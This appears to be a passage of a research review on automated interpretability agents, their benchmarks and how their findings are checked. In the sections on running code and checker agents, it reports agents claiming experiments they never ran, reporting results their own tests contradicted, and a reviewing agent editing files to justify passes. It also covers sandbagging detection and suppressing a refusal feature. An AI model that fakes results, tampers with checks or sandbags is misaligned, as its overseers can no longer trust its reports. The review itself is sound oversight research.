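Scoring the descriptions takes the most compute. Paulo and colleagues noted that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages, so a description mainly needs to convey whether the feature is active at all. Instead of asking the scoring model to predict exact activation values, they used simpler yes-or-no tests. In detection, the scoring model reads a description and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A description such as "forms of the verb return" might pass the fuzzing test but do worse on detection if the feature responds to the verb only in financial news.

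| Scoring method | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation of every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the right words are highlighted | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judge whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Measure how similar a passage is to the description | About $50 | 0.32 |

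Fuzzing was therefore much cheaper than simulation and closer to human judgement, at least on the 81 descriptions that people rated. Scoring a million features with both detection and fuzzing would still cost about $12,600, over 60 times as much as explaining them. Scoring was also the main expense in a smaller project, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which reports spending about $50 on 540 features, including $45 on scoring.

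The descriptions also depend on which excerpts the explainer reads. When it read only the passages with the highest activations, its descriptions were concise but often failed on passages that activated the feature weakly. When Paulo and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activations, the descriptions covered more cases, although some became too broad to be useful.

Some features have no simple description in terms of the inputs that activate them. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words associated with reputation, but the passages that activated it had no obvious common subject. Paulo and colleagues explained such features by steering them and describing the change in the model's output. Features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to score slightly better when explained this way. A low fuzzing score may therefore mean that the explainer should have described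 the feature's effect on output, not that the feature has no meaning.

### Agents that choose their own inputs

A one-pass explainer cannot test its guess. If every excerpt about trains also mentions a timetable, it cannot tell which of the two matters. The automated interpretability agent, which the MIT group presented in 2023, can test a guess by writing a new input and observing the result.

The same group built *FIND* (2023), a set of functions whose workings are known in advance, to measure how well the agent does. Some do arithmetic, some manipulate strings, and others imitate neurons that respond to a concept. The group made the functions harder by adding noise, combining them and building in exceptions. The agent sees only what each function returns for the inputs it chooses. For numerical and string functions, it writes code that should reproduce the results. For the imitation neurons,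 it writes a description, which a specially trained language model compares with the true behaviour.

The probe with "tree", "happiness" and "car" described earlier tested one of these imitation neurons. In MIT CSAIL's example, the agent concludes that the neuron is selective for road transportation and not for air or sea travel. The true answer is ground transportation, so the description is close but leaves out trains, which the agent would have discovered with one more test.

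Omissions like this were common. The agent did better than earlier methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. It usually got the general behaviour right but missed details in regions where a function was noisy or irregular, probably because it had tried too few inputs there. Giving it some relevant examples at the start improved its accuracy considerably. The one-pass method's excerpts therefore complement the agent's experiments, since excerpts show where a neuron is active and experiments establish which part of the excerpt is responsible. *FIND* concluded that language models alone were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability reliably. The models it tested are now more than three years old, so the failure rate is out of date, but any agent that stops sampling too early will make the same kind of error.

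Many of the same researchers built MAIA, the agent for image models. According to Bau Lab, a user asks what a neuron responds to, and the software passes the question to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, with a list of functions it can call. Some of these functions generate new images, and others edit existing ones. Editing is especially useful because a photograph contains many things that could activate the neuron. If the images that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass, the agent can replace the grass with sand in one copy, remove the dog from another, and compare the activations. GPT-4V is a closed commercial model, but a 2025 successor to MAIA called OpenMAIA runs on open-source models.

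### Testing rival explanations

An agent with one hypothesis may look for evidence that confirms it. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) keeps several hypotheses in competition. One loop explains a given feature, another finds features worth explaining, and a supervising agent directs the user's request to whichever loop is needed.

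For each hypothesis, the explaining agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the subject model and scores the hypothesis on seven measures. Some, such as detection and fuzzing, come from EleutherAI's work. Others compare the activations on the two sets of prompts or use a language model's judgement of how well the hypothesis fits. The system ranks the hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks. The agent then looks for weaknesses in the leading hypotheses and writes a revision, for up to four rounds in the main experiments.

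A feature in the first layer of a Gemma-2 model illustrates the process. The one-pass description was "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting", which did not mention that the passages were in informal French. The table gives the result of each revision. Separation here is Cohen's d, the difference in average activation between the two sets of prompts, measured in standard deviations.

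| Hypothesis | Main change | Separation | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass description | None | 0.00 | 4.07 |
| First revision | Adds colloquial French | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Second revision | Adds online communication | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Third revision | Drops online communication | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Fourth revision | Stresses pragmatic usage | 1.39 | 3.21 |

The first revision produced nearly all the improvement. The third was worse than the second, and the prompts it predicted would activate the feature activated it less than the control prompts did. Because the system keeps every hypothesis and its results, it could return to the second revision instead of reporting the last. In another case, two unrelated hypotheses, one about code and equations and the other about medical research, still had similar results after all the revisions. The system reported both and labelled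 the feature polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

Across many Gemma-2 features, a revised description ranked first 64% of the time when GPT-4o mini ran the revision loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present this as a consistent improvement over one-pass descriptions. But each ranking compared one original description with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and the GPT-4o mini result is well below it.

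The revisions' win rate by chance may be slightly lower than this suggests, because revisions of the same hypothesis resemble one another. If all four were the same, an equally good original would win half the time. Still, the win rates alone do not show that revising helps. A better test would compare the final hypothesis with the best of several one-pass descriptions, since Choi and colleagues had already found that the best description improves with more attempts. The loop costs about 34 times as much as one description, but almost any research group can afford the 0.6 cents per feature it costs with GPT-4o mini. The French example is stronger evidence than the averages, because anyone can read the passages and see that the original description left out the language.

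### Finding features worth explaining

All these methods start from a given neuron or feature. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents Spanish or a request for dangerous information may face thousands of candidates in every layer, which the second loop narrows down.

The agent first assembles prompts from several categories and records how strongly every feature responds to each one. After rescaling the values and compressing them into fewer dimensions, it treats each prompt as a point and connects it to its 15 nearest neighbours. Prompts that activate similar features end up close together, and a standard algorithm divides the graph into densely connected groups. The agent then tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. It corrects for the number of tests, because checking 16,000 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 800 false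 positives. It also discards features whose differences are real but tiny, and a language model screens the rest.

On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, the groups matched the languages much better than groups from two common clustering methods did. Their agreement score was 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.130 and 0.118. With 200 prompts per language instead of 500, and 17 languages, the same settings scored only 0.024 and divided the prompts into 271 groups. Clusters found from a small set of prompts may therefore not correspond to the categories a researcher cares about.

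For five language families, the statistics yielded 8,353 candidates, and the language model kept 69 in the final screening. These responded more strongly to the intended languages than to random prompts. The search also found features for mathematics, Python code and harmful content. In one test, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked for a feature related to explosives and then suppressed the one the agent found. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, while its refusal of an unrelated illegal request and its answers to harmless questions stayed the same. This is evidence that the feature helps cause the refusal, but the test used only a handful of prompts.

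The same search also works on neurons. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on a small model trained to have few internal connections, and compared the result with an earlier manual study of how the model closes quotation marks in Python. The agent found two of the four neurons identified in that study, in under two minutes instead of about a day. It missed one of the others because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and a search that contrasts categories will always miss components they have in common.

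### Neurons or trained features

For an organisation with little computing power, the choice between neurons and SAE features depends partly on cost. Neurons come with the model, but someone has to train SAEs, often one for each layer, and load them into memory alongside the model. Small groups often rely on SAEs that larger ones have published, which limits them to the models those groups chose. Studying a model throughout its training adds to the cost, because an SAE trained on one checkpoint may not suit the next.

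Researchers have used SAE features despite their drawbacks because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work on circuits did not test neurons fairly. Transluce first published the study in November 2025, along with the code for tracing circuits.

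They judged a circuit by two quantities. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by its average activation, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. Then:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula, but replaces the circuit and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose the whole model scores 4 and the fully replaced model scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 0.2, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it would contribute to the behaviour.

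Two changes made neurons competitive. The first was to measure each neuron's activation before the model mixes the activations together. Earlier studies had mostly measured the mixed output of a whole block of neurons, and the change made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was a better estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the output. The simplest such estimate multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 contributes about 0.6. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which simplifies the network before calculating the gradient. RelP needs one backward pass through the model where the older method used ten, and it gave more accurate circuits.

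With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to a perfect score on subject–verb agreement, matching SAEs of the same model. This is consistent with EleutherAI's result because the two studies measured different things, and a neuron can be important to a behaviour but hard to describe. Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, and neurons may do less well on behaviours that depend on broader concepts.

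The neuron search by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando adds some support, because it worked without an SAE. But the model they searched had few internal connections, which tends to make each neuron's role clearer than in an ordinary model.

### From units to circuits

Tracing a circuit produces a graph of neurons or features and the connections between them. In one well-known example, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It must get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for this question, then selected 23 by hand that had especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

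The resulting diagram is clear, but it leaves out more than 90% of the neurons the method found. Researchers also had to pick and sort the neurons by hand. Such work can take one or two researcher-hours per graph, so two groups have since automated it.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), a study by Transluce and Stanford, groups neurons by what they do. For each neuron, the system records which words of the prompt activated it and which next words it makes more or less likely. It then calculates how similar two neurons are in each respect, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore get a similarity of zero, whereas an ordinary average could still group them together. Language models then describe each group and score the descriptions by simulation.

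For the groups that people had defined for the Dallas question, the automated descriptions identified the relevant input about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78). They described the effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65), although the language model's score was the best of 20 attempts. Working from scratch, the system found a group that it labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching this group off cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. A person still has to decide how many groups there should be.

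The study also examined a failure that Transluce's investigator agents had found. When a user in a hurry complains of ridiculous advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take, the model sometimes recommends taking all of them. The system traced 150 rewordings of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Without intervention, 28% of responses were harmful. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling a group that responded to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The circuit partly explained why the prompt worked, which elicitation alone had not done.

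Some of the other labels were misleading. Switching off a group called "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful responses, though the label suggests that this might make the model less safe. Doubling a group called "unsafe pill advice framing" increased harmful responses, as the label suggests, but switching it off increased them even more. Anyone who plans to change a model based on such labels needs to test each change first.

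A simpler method may be enough for many graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a list of feature descriptions and asked it to group them. The features came from Gemma-2-2B transcoders, which are networks similar to SAEs that imitate what a layer computes. GPT-5 mini sorted the 50 most influential features first, assigned the others in batches and then merged or corrected the groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. It overlooked the relevant features in two of the other three, and the graph for the third contained none.

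At this price, researchers can explore without a particular question in mind. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten, two of which proved worth reporting. In one, the model being studied was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features related to rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features seem to have reflected what the model was about to write. Two findings from 1,000 graphs is a low yield, but annotating the graphs would have cost only about $50, while doing it by hand would have taken at least 1,000 hours. The method did less well on arithmetic, where its groups were too coarse to capture steps that researchers already knew about. It uses only the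 features' descriptions, and ignores where each feature sits in the network and how the features are connected.

### Linking explanation to correction

None of these systems repairs the models it explains. Barez's January 2026 research agenda from the University of Oxford, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes one that would. A specialist such as a doctor would question a model's answer and receive an explanation in medical terms. If the doctor objected, an agent would find the components responsible, compare several ways of changing them, permanently apply the least damaging one and report the side effects. The system is still a plan, which the agenda divides into eight research questions.

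Its most useful idea is to judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong, whereas the methods above mostly reward an explanation for predicting activations. This would be more expensive to test because it needs experts, but it is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

Making each correction permanent is riskier, as one of the agenda's examples shows. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. Barez treats this as an overreaction and has the system steer the model towards jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. If the system made that correction permanent, the model could become more likely to reassure later patients who need urgent care.

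## Checking whether an agent's explanation is right

Researchers need to know whether an agent's explanation is right before they change a model because of it. They can check an explanation of a single neuron by comparing the activations it predicts with the real ones. Explanations of circuits are harder to score because they are prose accounts of what each component contributes, and two quite different accounts can both be correct. One option is to give an agent a circuit that researchers have already explained, withhold their explanation, and compare the agent's with theirs. Haklay and colleagues ran this test on their own agent, then examined whether its fairly good scores were reliable evidence that it could explain circuits.

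### Repeating published findings

The best-known task they used is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this ability in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some of the heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent 18 of the 26 heads to explain.

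For each task, the agent received 20 prompts and a list of the components in the circuit, and had to work out what each component did. It could look at which earlier words an attention head attends to, or use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into next-word predictions. It could also use activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's answer changes. Only patching tests cause and effect, so the agent's instructions required it.

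| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 |
| Greater-than | Complete an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 12 |
| Acronyms | Supply the third letter of an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 |
| Coloured objects | Recall the colour of a listed object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 |
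| Entity tracking | Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 |

Claude then grouped the components by function. Haklay and colleagues measured how often GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to the right published ones, and how many components ended up in the corresponding published group. The agent made 6,382 tool calls. Its results were often close to the published ones but did not match them consistently. Overall, it did no better than the one-pass script.

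The scores don't measure how a system reached its answer, where the agent had an advantage. In one run on a name mover head, the agent replaced the people's names in the sentence with company names and concluded that the head responds only to human names. If correct, this finding adds to the published description, but the agent gets no credit for it because the judge only picks the closest published description.

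### Published answers that are themselves doubtful

Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the published answers. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

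The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published explanation describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the requested box and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. The best head attended most strongly to the correct object in 90% of prompts and the worst in 2%. Of the 40 heads, 28 did so in fewer than half the prompts. For five heads, the logit lens favoured a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time. The label may still describe what the 40 heads achieve together, but an agent loses marks if it accurately describes a head that doesn't fit the label.

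The large group also makes it easier to get a high score. An agent that called every head in this circuit a value fetcher would label 40 of the 64 heads correctly (63%) without running an experiment.

### Memory and informed guessing

Language models have also been trained on the papers that contain the answers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it tools or web access. Claude listed at least 16 of the 18 heads in the test by layer and number and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

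This was easy to miss in the agent's normal output. While analysing the circuit, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and seldom used the paper's terms. It also made mistakes, even though it could have recited most of the correct answers. One of the few visible signs was the phrase "name mover" in a description from the one-pass script.

A model can sometimes guess a paper's findings without remembering the paper. Claude consistently denied knowing the entity-tracking circuit, but it still suggested that the model being studied would link each object to its box, look up the box in the question and copy the object to the end. This is broadly the published account, and a careful reader could infer much of it from the prompt alone.

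To find out how much the systems relied on their experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with a shuffled copy:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Both the agent and the one-pass script became much less accurate once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone cannot explain their results, because Claude's accuracy would be expected to hardly change with α if it were only reciting the paper. Lower levels of noise had little effect, but this is weak evidence of memorisation, because an agent that examined the prompts carefully could still find the pattern. For example, if a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the correct name, then at an α of 0.6 the name keeps about 0.32, while the shuffled copy adds a false peak of about 0.48 somewhere else. Across ten prompts, the false peak moves around and the correct name keeps standing out.

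### Swapping components of supposedly equal function

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, then giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's output. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it reads from (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The check swaps each set separately and measures the effect on the model's next-word probabilities:

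distance = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A silhouette score then shows whether heads are closer to their own group than to other groups. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). For example, if a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2.

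On the five tasks tested, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, so they were better than chance but usually less coherent than the published ones. Individual runs varied widely, so a researcher could run the agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping, even for a circuit nobody has explained.

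The check assesses the groups but not the descriptions. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them punctuation detectors would get the same score as one that described them properly. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also seem interchangeable, whatever each of them does. Conversely, heads in different layers may do the same job on information that the model encodes differently, so swapping them could disrupt the model. For the coloured-objects task, the published groups scored only 0.02, and it is unclear from the score alone whether the groups or the check is at fault.

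### Circuits built with known answers

A test can avoid both memorised papers and doubtful labels by using new circuits whose workings are known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 such circuits. They come from small networks that earlier researchers trained to carry out short programs, so the program shows what each of the 163 components should do. In one task, the network reports the fraction of letters so far that are "x", which for "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Khan and colleagues left out two IOI networks because agents might recite the answer from memory.

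Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three. It then labels each component with one of five roles, describes it, and explains what the whole circuit does. Two judge models scored the descriptions from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the lower score.

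| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Description score | Correct account of the whole task | Code runs without errors | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $34 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Self-hosted |

The models' scores on the role labels are less impressive than they look, because a rule that called every attention head an "aggregator" and everything else a "mapper", the most common label for each type, would be right 64% of the time. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models scored below 0.6 on them.

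Most failures occurred when the agent tested its hypotheses. In a sample of 17 components, the three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half its code runs failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments more often tested only part of the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the overall task in 77% of cases, the same rate as HyVE with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A score based only on the final answer would not reflect these differences in evidence.

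The built circuits are much simpler than those in ordinary language models, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They chose ten components, including some that seem important but have little effect on the answer. Claude described eight correctly and two partly. It first proposed that one head was a main route for the third number, but disabling the head did not reduce accuracy. Claude then suggested the head was a backup and confirmed this by disabling it together with the two heads it backs up. Gemini, which had done best at describing the built circuits, got seven of the ten wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output correlated with the answer.

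### Correlated features and causal ones

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measures the same difficulty directly. Agents had to find the feature that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each search covered the 131,072 features of one sparse autoencoder. An agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activated, or measure particular features. It then submitted a single feature, which the benchmark compared with an expert reference using texts the agent had not seen.

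The first score, Rank, measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on texts that express the concept. If r is the submitted feature's average position and rₑ is the expert feature's, then:

Rank = 100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ)

The Activation score measures selectivity. It uses the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept activates the feature more than a randomly chosen text without it:

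Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

For Steering, the evaluator steers the model with the feature while it answers 20 unrelated instructions. A judge model rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears in each answer. The average rating T is compared with the averages for normal answers and for answers steered in a random direction:

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T − max(T_normal, T_random)) / 4)

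The overall score is the mean of the three. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on 20 tasks, three times each.

| Score | Best agent | Agent's result | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 100.0 |
| Activation | Kimi K3 | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | Grok 4.6 | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Agents came close to the expert reference on selectivity but scored little more than half as high on steering. Selectivity is easier because an agent can test it directly by writing contrasting texts. In a search for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that responded to sentences about cats, then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The candidate responded to those too, so Opus 5 concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

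A feature's activations do not show whether it can steer the model, because that depends on what later layers do with the feature's direction. For example, a feature that responds to typical Portuguese word endings might separate Portuguese from Spanish perfectly but have no influence on which language the model writes in. The agents' tool returned only activations, so the agents had to submit a feature without trying to steer with it. This probably explains part of the gap, although Tan and colleagues also used activations to select most of the expert features.

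Agents also sometimes misread their own results. In another run, Opus 5 submitted a "Portuguese" feature that had responded more strongly to an English sentence (4.50) than to its Portuguese translation (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and chose one that responded strongly to a medical history containing no symptoms. It dismissed this response as negligible in its report.

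The expert reference also has weaknesses. Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts when they selected the expert features, which favours those features on the Activation score. The expert feature for Portuguese also responded more strongly to an English paragraph about the language (33.7) than to two passages written in Portuguese (21.0 and 26.8). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that did not respond to the English paragraph and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). But its average position was 643rd, compared with 13th for the expert's, so its Rank score was only 4. This reduced its overall score to 64, compared with 95 for the expert feature.

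A feature can also get a high Steering score while damaging the model's output, because the score does not penalise such damage. For property listings, two features chosen by agents brought out the concept more than twice as strongly as the expert feature, but they made 33% and 53% of the answers incoherent, repetitive or otherwise unusable.

### Running the code behind the claim

All these tests work only if the agent really ran the experiments it reports. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) describes some agents that claimed to have disabled components to measure their effect, but whose code contained no such experiment. In another case, an agent's "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component was on a list the agent had been given. Tan argues that agents can now run interpretability experiments easily enough, and that the bottleneck is reviewing and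 trusting their work.

A group at the University of Chicago built MechEvalAgent to check whether an agent's explanation is right. The agent, which Bai and colleagues describe in full, answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about a research project's report, code and data. For coherence, it checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, it runs the code, and a fresh session repeats the experiments without seeing the original report. For generalisation, it looks for at least one new example or model on which the finding holds.

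Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating known work and half by investigating open questions. The other 10 were published human projects. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures include minor faults, such as repeated code and errors that an agent corrected later, so they do not mean most conclusions were wrong. Human projects passed 79% of the checks, only slightly more than the agents' projects.

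Some of the failures were serious. One agent used only the first 20 examples to measure how well its circuit for acronyms matched the full model, and its report misdescribed the experiment by leaving this out. When MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset, the score improved from 0.66 to 0.72. In a project on unanswerable questions, disabling the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

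Another agent, repeating the IOI study, said its evidence "strongly supports" the published hypothesis, but in its test the circuit alone achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the paper's conclusion from training. If so, memorisation can not only affect benchmark scores but also lead an agent to report a well-known result that its own experiment contradicts.

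MechEvalAgent reviewed projects much better when it ran their code. The full system, which does this, agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of checks. Versions that read only the report, or read the code without running it, agreed on about 45% and failed too many projects. The full system usually took less than an hour per review.

### When the checker is also an agent

MechEvalAgent has some of the same faults as the agents it reviews. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and tracked changes to them, which is safer than relying on instructions. They also noticed that it used ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving a negative verdict.

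To counter this leniency, they ran each review three times and passed an item only if all three runs passed it. This makes false alarms more likely. If a single run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, and errors are independent between runs, the combined review will wrongly fail it 14% of the time. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, agreement with the human reviewers rose to 89%.

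The human reviewers found 87 issues, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 that they had not. In one project, a reviewer criticised the research agent for changing models without a reason, but the code showed that it did so only after the first model failed to load. In another, MechEvalAgent missed that a figure presented as an average over several tasks came from just one, but a reviewer noticed.

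The overlap gives a rough idea of how many issues both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same method gives 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153 issues in total. Since the reviewers and the agent found 138 together, about 15 would remain. The estimate assumes that every reported issue was real and that people and agents miss things independently. If both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, the true number is higher.

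It is even harder to assume that a check is independent when one model checks another of the same kind. In MechEvalAgent's reproducibility check, the model that ran the experiment repeats it in a new session, so it may have the same blind spots and draw on the same memorised papers both times. Khan and colleagues reduced a similar risk by using judge models from two companies and taking the lower score. The judges' scores for component descriptions agreed well with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

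They matched less well, at 0.44, on whether a proposed experiment would test its hypothesis. The two human annotators agreed even less with each other, at 0.37. Researchers therefore have no reliable human standard for judging an AI checker on this question, although this question matters more than whether the code runs.

Chenhao Tan says his group does not yet know how to evaluate its evaluator. One partial solution would be to plant errors in sound projects and count how many the evaluator finds, much as Khan and colleagues tested their agent on circuits with known answers. This would measure how well the evaluator catches the errors people think to plant, but it could do worse on unfamiliar ones.

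## Training models to answer questions about other models

Each tool described so far handles one kind of question. An investigator agent finds prompts that bring out a behaviour, and an explainer describes a neuron. An auditor may also want to know whether a model has a goal it would deny, or whether its chain of thought affects its answer. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one oversight model to handle all of these questions. A researcher would ask a question in ordinary language, and the model would turn it into an experiment, propose inputs that should give a positive result, and supply code the researcher can run to check.

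Steinhardt had argued six months earlier, in an essay on oversight assistants, that questions about AI systems share a common structure. They concern what happened, what could happen or why something happened, and the evidence lies in a model's behaviour, its internal representations or its training data.

| Evidence | What happened | What could happen | Why it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Reading agent transcripts | Eliciting a behaviour | Varying the input to see what matters |
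| Representations | Describing neurons and features | Finding inputs that activate a feature | Tracing circuits |
| Training data | Searching a dataset for a kind of content | Finding training sets that produce a behaviour | Tracing a behaviour to training examples |

Steinhardt's argument that answers are easier to check than to find applies to every cell. The July plan replaces the separate checks with a single format.

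### The subject model as a world

Under this plan, an experimenter treats the subject model as a small world. They can change its prompt, steer or replace its activations, or fine-tune its weights, and can measure its outputs and activations. A Python program, which Steinhardt calls a Pythonic world model, combines these actions and measurements into an experiment and prints the relevant results.

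The main example is a program that checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. It starts from a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems that might appear in a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit the description. The subject model answers each task twice, once as written and once under a heading that labels it a safety evaluation. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10. The program subtracts the average rating with the heading from the average without it and prints whether the gap exceeds 1.5 points. It then prints the task description.

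Run forwards, the program tests one kind of task. An auditor needs to work backwards, from a large gap to the kinds of task that produce one. Bayes' rule gives the answer, as it did for elicitation:

p(task description | large gap) ∝ p(task description) × p(large gap | task description)

In an invented example, there are only three kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Share of all descriptions | Chance of a large gap | Share given a large gap |
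|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 90% | 1% | 27% |
| Finding security flaws | 9% | 20% | 55% |
| Helping to train AI models | 1% | 60% | 18% |

Computing these shares directly would mean running the program on a huge number of descriptions. The plan is instead to train a language model to estimate them from the program's printed records. The program uses each description before it measures the gap, but prints the description after the gap. When a record shows a large gap, a language model that has learned to continue such records will therefore use ordinary next-token prediction to write a description that probably led to it.

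### How much the hypothesis covers

Steinhardt's oversight-as-inference hypothesis is that any well-defined oversight question reduces to Bayesian inference over the outputs of a program that can call the subject model, the oversight model itself, other language models and human judges.

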